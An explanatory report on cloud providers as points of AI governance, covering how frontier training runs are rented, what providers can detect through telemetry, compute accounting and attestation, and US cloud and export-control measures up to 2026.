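# Cloud providers as points of AI governance: safety requirements for large-scale computing, and the cost of adding them late

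## What do AI developers buy from cloud providers, and why do governments look to them?

A cloud provider rents out computing power over a network. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure are two of the largest. Most of their customers use them for ordinary work such as hosting websites, storing records and running company software. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rent computing power from them on a far larger scale. Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands or tens of thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months, and several leading developers do not own enough of them.

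If a developer cannot train a model without a cloud provider, a government might require the provider to check that the developer meets certain safety conditions, and to withhold the machines if the developer does not. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) first set out this idea in full. The idea raises the questions of whether a government can make cloud providers enforce such conditions on customers who train large models, and what the drawbacks of waiting are when companies are already signing contracts and putting up buildings that will last for many years.

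### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI needs, mostly vast numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google makes chips called TPUs, and Amazon makes one called Trainium. One computer holds several chips, often eight. A cluster is a group of these computers connected by very fast links so that they can share a single job. A data centre is the building that houses clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. People in the field call processing power "compute" and measure it in operations (single calculations) or chip-hours.

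Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a model learns from data as software repeatedly passes text or images through it, measures how wrong its output is, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A training run eventually ends, but inference continues for as long as people use the product.

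How a developer splits its computing between training models and serving customers determines how much of it a rule about training would affect. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. It spent less than a third of that on serving customers and most of it on research and development, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Research presumably includes many experiments and abandoned attempts, so the runs that produced released models took a smaller share.

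### What the customer controls

Developers usually rent computing through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards institute, describes IaaS as a service in which the provider supplies processing, storage and networks, and the customer can "deploy and run arbitrary software" on them, including operating systems. The provider keeps control of the underlying infrastructure and meters use to bill the customer. With software as a service, such as web-based email, the customer gets only a finished application and perhaps a few settings.

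AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* draws the line between the provider's and the customer's responsibilities just above the virtualisation layer, the software that divides a physical machine into separate virtual ones. AWS operates that layer and everything below it, down to the physical security of the building. The customer manages the operating system inside its virtual machine, along with its programs, data and choice of encryption. Some customers instead rent "bare metal", a machine without a virtualisation layer, and run all the software themselves. Heim and colleagues point out that the provider still controls the network in this case.

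A provider of this kind knows how many machines a customer has and for how long, but it does not need to know what the customer's program is for.

### One training run from start to finish

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how Arcee, an AI developer, trained a model called Trinity Large on a cluster that another company managed. The run used 2,048 chips, which is small for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. *MoFa*, a 2025 paper on predicting training performance, reports that large runs typically use tens of thousands. The Arcee run still shows how a developer and the company managing its cluster divide the work.

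A training run begins with a reservation, which the provider controls. AWS sells short-term reservations to any customer under the terms published in its *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. The customer names a type of chip, a number of machines, a duration and a range of dates up to eight weeks ahead. AWS then offers a block of machines at a price based on current supply and demand. The longest reservation is 182 days and the largest is 256 machines, or 2,048 chips at eight per machine, as many as Arcee used. AWS places the machines close together on the fast network that a training job needs, according to its *Capacity Blocks for ML*. The biggest developers negotiate their own contracts instead. Anthropic's contracts last from one to 20 years, as Forlini (2026) reported from the company's prospectus in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

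Next the developer decides on the model's design and its training data. Arcee chose the number of layers, the size of each and the training method. It left the data to a specialist firm, DatologyAI, which assembled the text and artificially generated more than eight trillion tokens of it. A token is a word or a piece of one, and Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion of them. The company that manages the machines doesn't need to be involved in any of this work.

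Arcee then loaded its training software onto the cluster, which the firm Prime Intellect managed. The software, a modified version of the open-source program TorchTitan, spreads the model and the data across all the chips. The chips exchange results at every step, so the whole job runs at the pace of the slowest machine and may stop if one fails.

Machines fail often at this scale. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 chips. Training software therefore periodically saves the complete state of the run, called a checkpoint, and after a failure the run resumes from the last one. Arcee kept spare machines ready and ran a monitor that raised an alarm whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step.

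Keeping a training run going takes some cooperation between the people who operate the machines and the people who train the model. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a Korean cluster of 504 chips on which five organisations, including the model's developer, the chip maker and a storage company, shared one monitoring system. Together they traced a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 machines ran at once and never in tests on two to four. Lablup's infrastructure software allocated machines, stored checkpoints, isolated faulty hardware and restarted jobs, but left the developer's training software to track whether the model was learning. So operators and developers do exchange detailed technical data when both gain by it, but the data here concerned how well the machines were working and revealed little about what the model could do.

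Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. The developer usually trains the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers, before deploying it. The provider takes back its machines when the rental ends. AWS starts shutting them down 30 or 60 minutes before a reservation expires, depending on the type, even if the customer hasn't finished, and clears them for the next customer. By then the developer can have copied the weights elsewhere. A provider therefore has the most leverage over a model before and during training, and keeps some afterwards only if the developer also rents its machines for inference.

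### Who supplies the machines

The largest suppliers are the hyperscalers, a few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that operate data centres around the world for all kinds of customers. Newer, specialised AI clouds, or "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, concentrate on renting out AI chips. Some developers own their machines. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own buildings, and Meta runs large data centres for its own use.

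In practice the categories overlap. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Forlini reports that it also has a series of deals with SpaceX, the rocket company. SpaceX owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so one of Anthropic's suppliers is also a rival developer. Google is one too, as are Amazon and Microsoft to some degree. The hyperscalers own most of the capacity Anthropic uses, the industry analyst Nick Patience wrote in November 2026. But Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns its jobs to four different makes of chip across these suppliers, partly to avoid depending on any one of them. If a safety rule bound only one supplier, such a customer could move its work to another.

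Anthropic is also moving towards data centres of its own, under the name Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment from them for five years. Legislators would have to decide whether such a partner counts as a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and preferred the broader term "compute provider", which includes companies that supply only themselves. Under their proposal, a developer could not escape the rules by calling its usage internal. They conceded, though, that a company overseeing itself has a strong incentive to be lenient, and suggested inspections by the regulator or protection for whistleblowers to make up for the lack of outside oversight.

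### Why compute attracts regulators

The three technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it at almost no cost and send it anywhere, whereas compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case for regulating AI through compute on this difference, and names four properties that make this approach practical.

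Large-scale compute is detectable, because thousands of chips in one place draw a lot of power and are hard to hide. It is excludable, because the owner of a chip can refuse to let someone use it. It is also quantifiable. Meta's run of 54 days on up to 16,384 chips used at most 21 million chip-hours, which an operator can calculate from its own records. There is no comparable unit for the quality of an algorithm. Because compute can be measured, legislators can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

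The fourth property is concentration. Very few companies design advanced AI chips, manufacture them or build the equipment used to make them. Cloud provision is less concentrated than those stages but still significantly concentrated, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024).

Compute is still not a good measure of danger. The same three authors give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can. Its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required, and a rule strict enough to cover a harmful model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Better algorithms and chips also keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Whoever controls access to compute also gains power that a government or a company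 could abuse. The authors accept these drawbacks and conclude that compute rules suit risks from a small number of very large models. That seems right, and in that case a cloud provider also has only a few customers to watch.

### The four roles

Governments have long used private companies, known in this role as regulatory intermediaries, to apply rules to the companies' own customers. Banks must verify their customers' identities, keep records of their transactions and act to stop illicit transfers. Airlines must keep records on their passengers, check their identities and in some cases refuse to let them board.

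In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers verify their customers' identity as banks do, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). The 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues went well beyond identity checks and proposed making providers general intermediaries between governments and AI developers. It argued partly that this would be efficient, because one provider serves several AI firms and can identify the few customers that matter by how much compute they use, leaving the rest alone. There are also far fewer providers able to support frontier training than banks.

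The paper gives providers four roles. The first is to secure the systems they host, for example by helping to prevent the theft of a model's weights. The second is to keep records of who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model involved in an accident to the company that trained it.

Verification, the third role, requires more initiative from the provider. If a customer said it was training several small models, each below the legal threshold, the provider would check that claim against the pattern of use on its machines. It would refer the case to the regulator if the pattern looked like one large run. The last role is enforcement: a provider might refuse compute for a run above the threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Heim and colleagues deliberately separate verification from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because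 of information from the police, without having detected anything itself, and a violation it did detect might lead to a fine but no loss of access. They also treat reporting to the government as a separate duty, since a provider can hold records for years and hand them over only when the law requires it.

The paper describes its proposal as a conceptual model, parts of which need further work before anyone could put them into practice. Of the four roles, security and record keeping would demand less of providers, which already guard their buildings and keep usage records because their business depends on both. Verification and enforcement would demand more, since a provider would have to investigate a paying customer and perhaps turn it away. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also investors in one such customer, Anthropic.

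## What can a cloud provider see of a training run, and what can it stop?

A provider can check a customer's claims only against data the provider itself holds. To find out what data providers hold, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and conducted six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The data form layers, from the name on the account down to the program the customer runs.

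### The layers of data

Every provider collects its customers' names, billing addresses and payment details, along with the internet addresses they log in from. These details link a set of machines to a person or company, which an investigator needs to do after an accident. But they don't show what the customer is running on the machines, and a customer can falsify many of them. Very few customers rent enough machines to train a frontier model, so a provider could afford to find out who owns and controls each of these customers, as banks do for their riskier clients.

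Billing records list the type and number of machines a customer rented, and for how many hours. Providers already keep these records to charge customers, who can hardly alter them because the provider makes them. From these records, a provider can work out the most computing a customer could have done on its machines, though not what the machines did. Someone who rented 200 chips for a month can't have trained a frontier model on them. Billing records alone are therefore enough for a provider to rule out frontier training by nearly all of its customers.

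The next layer covers how much power each machine in the cluster draws and how much data passes between machines. Providers collect this information to find faults. It also shows which machines are working together on one job and whether that job communicates much with the internet. A training run usually does so much less than a chatbot service.

Chip-level data record how busy each chip's processing cores are and how fast data moves in and out of its memory. Heim and colleagues found that some providers collect these readings. More recently, while testing AI clouds for *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) came across monitoring dashboards with live figures for chip utilisation and traffic on the links between chips.

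A provider can't always rely on such readings, because on a bare-metal machine the customer controls the software that reads the chip's counters and could make it report false values. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current chips offer few readings that remain reliable when nobody can verify the rest of the machine. The leading AI developers, who matter most to a regulator, are also the customers who limit their provider's access the most. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent bare metal and generally give the operator read-only access to their systems.

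The innermost layer is the customer's code and data, which providers by design don't collect. Their terms of service let staff look at customer content only to keep the machines running or when the law requires it. This layer holds the answers to most safety questions, such as what data a model was trained on and how it behaves.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring from usage data what kind of job a customer is running. It works because training and inference use chips differently. Inference only passes data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The weights are then updated. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat this cycle in sync, and each cycle produces a burst of traffic between machines.

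The early evidence for classification came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records of over 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues cited this result in 2024 but cautioned that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware and with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. Heim and colleagues also worried that a 5% error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

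A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 jobs in a year, ten of which are training runs large enough to interest the regulator, and the classifier mislabels 5% of these runs and 5% of the other jobs. It will catch nine or ten of the large runs, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false.

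The classifier raises far fewer false alarms if the provider first uses its billing records to discard every job too small to matter. If 40 jobs remain, including the same ten real runs, it raises only one or two. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that the provider start with the hardware a customer has rented, ask the customer to declare what it is for, and use the classifier to check the declaration. A person would then review doubtful cases more closely.

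Accuracy has improved since. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting these doesn't slow the customer's job, whereas a more detailed profiling tool can make it many times slower. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and it remained accurate on chip models missing from its training data. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training. In the example of 1,000 jobs, that is still about 30 false alarms for ten real training runs. Rahman and Tajdari note that the alarm threshold is adjustable, and that a provider would probably set it higher than a regulator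 would, to avoid accusing paying customers.

Other researchers measure electricity from outside the chip, so they don't have to trust its software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for AI models that were not in its training data. Weight updates were the easiest to recognise, because the chip is then mostly moving data and draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp had in mind an inspector who distrusts the data centre's owner, but a cloud provider monitoring a customer is better placed to use the method because it owns the cables.

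Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested something close to the check on declarations that Heim and colleagues had proposed. He recorded the current a chip draws during permitted work, then monitored the chip for departures from that recording. The monitor found all 188 episodes of training that he had placed among the permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 10,000 chips watched separately would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so an operator would have to combine the signals. The method also needs a recording of everything the customer is allowed to do. When Kimpson left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor flagged all work of that kind. AI developers change their software constantly, and each change might require a new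 recording.

A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler. In April 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, could find no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) published some that October in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. In simulations, a program that tracked this rhythm as it drifted detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

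None of these studies tested a real job on more than eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands of times as many. Training may well be easier to recognise at that scale, since so many machines work in step, but that remains to be shown. Detection rates also drop, sometimes steeply, when a customer disguises its work. Ansari rates classification as ready to deploy where customers cooperate and needing more engineering where they don't, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

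### Counting the operations

Compute accounting asks how much a customer has computed, whatever the purpose. The basic formula is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, which is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The provider has the number of chips and the time in its billing records and can look up the peak speed, but it has to assume or measure the utilisation.

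A training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold that the US government used in 2023, would need about 38,000 Nvidia H100 chips if it were spread over 90 days at 34% utilisation. With an assumed peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, each chip would perform about 336 trillion useful operations a second, or 2.6 × 10^21 over the 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run would need around 60,000 H100s, which implies a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations a second per chip. The estimate depends on that assumed speed. A provider told to watch only customers with at least 60,000 H100s would overlook a customer with 40,000 that could cross the threshold in the same 90 days. Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. The table assumes that a B200 reaches 2,250 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and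 twice that with 8-bit ones.

| Chip | Assumed peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Chips needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| H100, as implied by Heim and colleagues | 630 | 60,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 38,000 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 17,000 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 8,400 |

A rule written as a number of chips would therefore go out of date with every new chip generation. The rule would last longer if it were written in operations and the regulator told providers which peak speed to use.

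The same arithmetic can also show that a customer's training run is too small to reach a threshold. AWS's largest and longest self-service reservation is 2,048 chips for 182 days. If these are H100s working with 16-bit numbers, they can perform at most 3.2 × 10^25 operations running without pause, about a third of 10^26. At 34% utilisation they would perform 1.1 × 10^25, just above the 10^25 at which the EU's extra duties begin. AWS could therefore ignore such customers under a 10^26 threshold, but would have to look at some of them under the EU's.

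The provider can get a closer estimate by measuring what the machines do. Chips count the instructions they carry out, and the flow of data to memory is a second indicator. Power use is a rougher one, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Even a perfect measurement gives only an upper limit on the computing used for any one model, since a customer may divide its machines among several jobs. To split the total, the provider has to classify the jobs, and it needs other providers' records if the customer also trains the model on their machines.

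Legal thresholds count only training compute, but a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses more compute at inference. A provider could count training compute correctly and still miss such a model.

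### Proving what the provider cannot see

If the law required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, the developer would put questions to the model and score the answers. The provider's instruments would register this as inference, like any other use of the model. Similarly, a provider can measure the size of the training files a customer loads, but cannot tell a collection of novels from a collection of virus genomes.

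The obstacle is only partly technical. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that on an ordinary machine the weights, questions and answers sit unencrypted in memory, where somebody with enough control over the machine could read them. Providers promise not to read this data. Heim and colleagues reject the idea of requiring them to, and it's hard to imagine a frontier developer accepting such a requirement when some providers develop rival models.

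Confidential computing might let the customer prove a particular fact without revealing everything else. The hardware encrypts the customer's code and data while they are in use, so that even the operator of the machine can't read them. It can also provide evidence of what software it is running, which is called attestation. When the protected area starts up, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded there, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program they have already examined. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that cloud providers already sell confidential computing, mostly to customers who want secrecy.

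Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for safety tests on Nitro Enclaves, AWS's version of the technology. The developer sends an encrypted model into the protected area, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material. After the test runs there, the hardware signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one that was tested.

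The prototype worked, but slowly. It ran on ordinary processors because Nitro Enclaves could not use AI chips. Its model had eight billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards, and Schnabl and colleagues still had to compress it. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. Compression probably explains part of the fall in the model's score on a general knowledge test, from 58.9% to 51.4%. The proof is only as trustworthy as the hardware maker, which here is AWS, so a regulator who suspected AWS of shielding a customer would want a second manufacturer's hardware to confirm the result.

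By 2026, AI chips had removed much of the speed problem. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, compared the same eight-B200 machine with protection on and off. Protection reduced inference speed by 1 to 3% when they had configured the software well, and training speed by 10 to 13%. The loss is larger with standard software, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports about 26% for one common inference program on the newer B300. In both studies, the chip calculates almost as fast with protection on, and the delay arises where encrypted data passes between components.

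A safety test needs only as many machines as it takes to run the model, so for many models the technology is nearly ready. It is less ready for training, where a loss of 10 to 13% on the 17,000-chip run in the table would require roughly 2,000 more B200s. The true loss may be higher, because Asad and Grunseid used a single machine, and in a frontier run much of the traffic passes between machines. They expected that traffic to be harder to protect but did not measure it. They also assumed the technology was secure and tested only its speed.

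There is also a logical limit on what a developer can prove about training data. Attesting a run can establish that a certain dataset was used, but proving that a forbidden dataset was never used would also require ruling out unattested runs. Compute accounting might help, because if the attested runs used all the operations the customer could have performed, the customer could not have done another run. No one has yet demonstrated this at scale, and Ansari judged in April 2026 that cryptographic proof of what went into a training run still required basic research and development.

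Confidential computing also reduces what a provider can see. Nvidia switches off detailed profiling in this mode because it could leak the data the customer wants to protect. The provider can still measure power use from outside. A regulator who wanted both classification and attestation would have to make sure that the second didn't undermine the first, and should probably remember that attestation proves only that a given test gave a given score. People who understand the model would still have to judge whether the test was a good one.

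### Cutting off a customer, and blocking a model

A provider can stop a customer much more easily than it can find out what the customer is doing. It can close an account, end a reservation or disconnect the machines from the network, and routinely does. It can also take milder steps, such as refusing to rent out more chips, reducing the number a customer already has, or suspending one large job while the regulator investigates. With compute accounting, it could halt a job when the total reached the customer's permitted amount.

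Closing an account stops everything the customer runs there, including products that other people depend on. It doesn't destroy the model, and a developer that has copied its latest checkpoint elsewhere can resume the run on another provider's machines. That might take a day for a small job, but a developer that needs 17,000 connected B200s would probably struggle to find them at short notice. The threat of closure is therefore most effective against the large developers that safety rules are aimed at.

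Heim and colleagues judged that providers couldn't block a particular model without looking at customers' code or data. To enforce a regulator's ban on a model, a provider would have to recognise the model's weights among all the files on the machines it rents out. A provider can withdraw a model that it offers as a finished service of its own, but it has no such control over models that customers run on rented machines.

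Attestation could in principle reverse the burden, so that large customers had to prove that they were running an approved model before the machines would work. But a fingerprint identifies only an exact copy. A developer that trained the model a little further would have a new fingerprint and would need a new approval, and developers do this all the time. The scheme would also require every large customer to use confidential computing. For the time being, a regulator who wants to stop a model on rented machines has to identify the company running it and have the provider act against the account. (Controls built into the chips themselves are another possibility, and a slower one.)

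### How well providers protect what they host

Providers guard their buildings, update the machines' built-in software and keep customers' networks separate. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that these measures would stop most opportunistic attackers if the customer also handled its share of security well, but would almost certainly not stop a skilled team backed by a state. The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) describes continued attacks by states on cloud systems and finds the institutions that track and repair cloud vulnerabilities inadequate for AI.

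In the SemiAnalysis tests of newer clouds, Nanos and colleagues examined 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. They used only weaknesses that were already public, some of them for more than three years. On several clusters they could see information about other customers, including banks, universities, AI labs and one country's national intelligence agency. On the worst, they used two accounts of their own to show that one customer could run programs on another's machines. The providers fixed the faults after hearing of them. These are individual cases, chosen partly because they are alarming, so they don't show how common such faults are.

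The large clouds did better. In one comparison, Microsoft Azure passed all four software checks while an unnamed smaller provider failed all four, but elsewhere Azure was running an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum. The large clouds also invite outside researchers to report flaws, and some pay well for the reports. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for them. Each large cloud still decides which of its own flaws to disclose, so outsiders learn less than they might. The Atlantic Council cites Oracle's communications about an incident in May 2025 as an example of how little a company can choose to say.

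Frontier developers avoid some of these dangers by renting whole machines, because many of the worst faults arose where several customers shared one machine or one control system. The networks and monitoring tools around the machines are often still shared, however. One provider gave each customer a dashboard meant to show only that customer's data, but the access key behind it could read the records of every customer on the system. Those records included chip utilisation and traffic between chips, the same data that a provider would use to classify workloads under proposals for oversight. A law that required providers to collect more of this data and keep it for longer would also have to require them to protect it better.

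## What have governments already required of cloud providers?

Since 2021, the US government has repeatedly tried to make cloud providers find out who rents their machines and what for. Most attempts were meant to improve cybersecurity, because hackers often attack from rented computers, or to support export controls, which keep sensitive technology away from rival states. AI safety was a main purpose of only one, a set of reporting duties that lasted less than 15 months. Several of the other measures never became binding. An export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 binds the operators of data centres abroad and goes further than any earlier measure in controlling who may rent AI chips.

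### Identifying foreign customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and closed their accounts before investigators could trace them. It required the Commerce Department to write rules making US providers of infrastructure as a service verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also let the department restrict or forbid accounts for foreigners it linked to hacking. Providers had no new duties under the order until Commerce issued a rule.

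President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, of 30 October 2023, required any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training run, the protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. This applied to cloud providers even when customers were renting the machines.

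These duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. By the end of January 2024, the Commerce Department was using it to collect reports from developers, and that September the department proposed making the reports quarterly. This was AI safety regulation in the ordinary sense, since the government was asking what a model could do. But the government did not require developers to pass a test or cloud providers to deny computing power to those that failed.

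The same order also told Commerce to add AI to the identity checks planned since 2021. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to do both. It would have required each US provider to have a written customer identification programme, certify it to Commerce each year and make sure that foreign resellers of its services ran their own. For every foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect a name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and internet addresses, and find out who ultimately owned the account. Providers can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, so in practice they would have had to ask all of them.

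The proposal's second part would have required a provider to report, within 15 days, any deal with a foreign customer that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later. Providers would have had difficulty applying the words "could result", because they usually can't see what a customer's model is able to do. The duty covered only foreign customers, so a provider would not have had to report an American company that trained the same model on the same machines.

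Commerce took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the reporting duties for developers and clusters, and removed the instruction on which the proposed training reports were based. The 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still finish the customer identification half of the proposal, but it appears not to have issued a final rule.

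### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

Export controls also had a gap for rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge to certain countries or companies. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia and the company receives only the results of its calculations, so the rental does not count as an export in this sense.

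BIS accepted this reasoning in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Similarly, BIS didn't count a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, so long as the user couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

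Whether export controls covered cloud computing hardly mattered for AI until October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country, but the subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a local cloud provider. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware.

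### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to control data centres by deciding which operators could receive chips easily. Under a programme that began in October 2024, a foreign data centre could apply for a single approval that let American exporters supply it without a licence for each shipment. The host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure there (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

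Three months later, in the last week of Biden's presidency, the AI Diffusion Rule extended this approach to most of the world. The rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), controlled chips and the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. Exports to the closest allies would need no licence. A large middle group could expect licences to be approved, and the bottom tier, which included China, could expect them to be refused. The rule also aimed to limit China's use of data centres in third countries.

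For a large cloud company, the most important part was a status called universal validated end user. A company with this status could build in many countries under a single approval, provided it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies and put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. So an American provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 outside the allied group, with at most 70,000 in any single country there, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. A second status, for companies that didn't qualify for the first, covered one country at a time and capped the number of chips.

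Approved operators also had to protect their data centres. The guidelines, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, call for a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, complying with export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. A safety regulator would want some of these protections too, because they make it harder to steal a model's weights. BIS wanted them mainly to keep chips and models from foreign rivals, and an operator's approval did not depend on whether its customers had tested their models.

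Companies were to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025 and with the basic security obligations from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). But in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. At the same time, it warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider if they knew the chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction, but this warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

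Although the government had said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, the guidelines for approved operators were still in the published regulations in August 2026. Companies also couldn't be sure which older requirements still applied, because the rule had restated some of them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, so anyone planning a data centre abroad had to work with unenforced regulations for a year and a half.

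### Customer checks for chips sold to China

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed the bureau to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case. Previously, the bureau had expected to refuse them. This export-control measure also places requirements on whoever operates the chips in China.

The seller must show that the exports won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, though it may test a sample from each batch, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, according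 to the text in the Federal Register. The application must also list remote users in China and several other named countries.

In its H200 policy, BIS treats a cloud operator in China as a regulatory intermediary that checks its own customers against American restrictions. US officials have little power to inspect the operator there, and the published conditions do not obviously solve that problem. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the policy to create enforcement challenges and to give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have had.

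### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, a few days before the H200 rule, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate a foreigner's use of controlled items over the internet or through a cloud service. The 2009 opinion's reasoning would then no longer apply, because BIS would not need to find that something had been exported.

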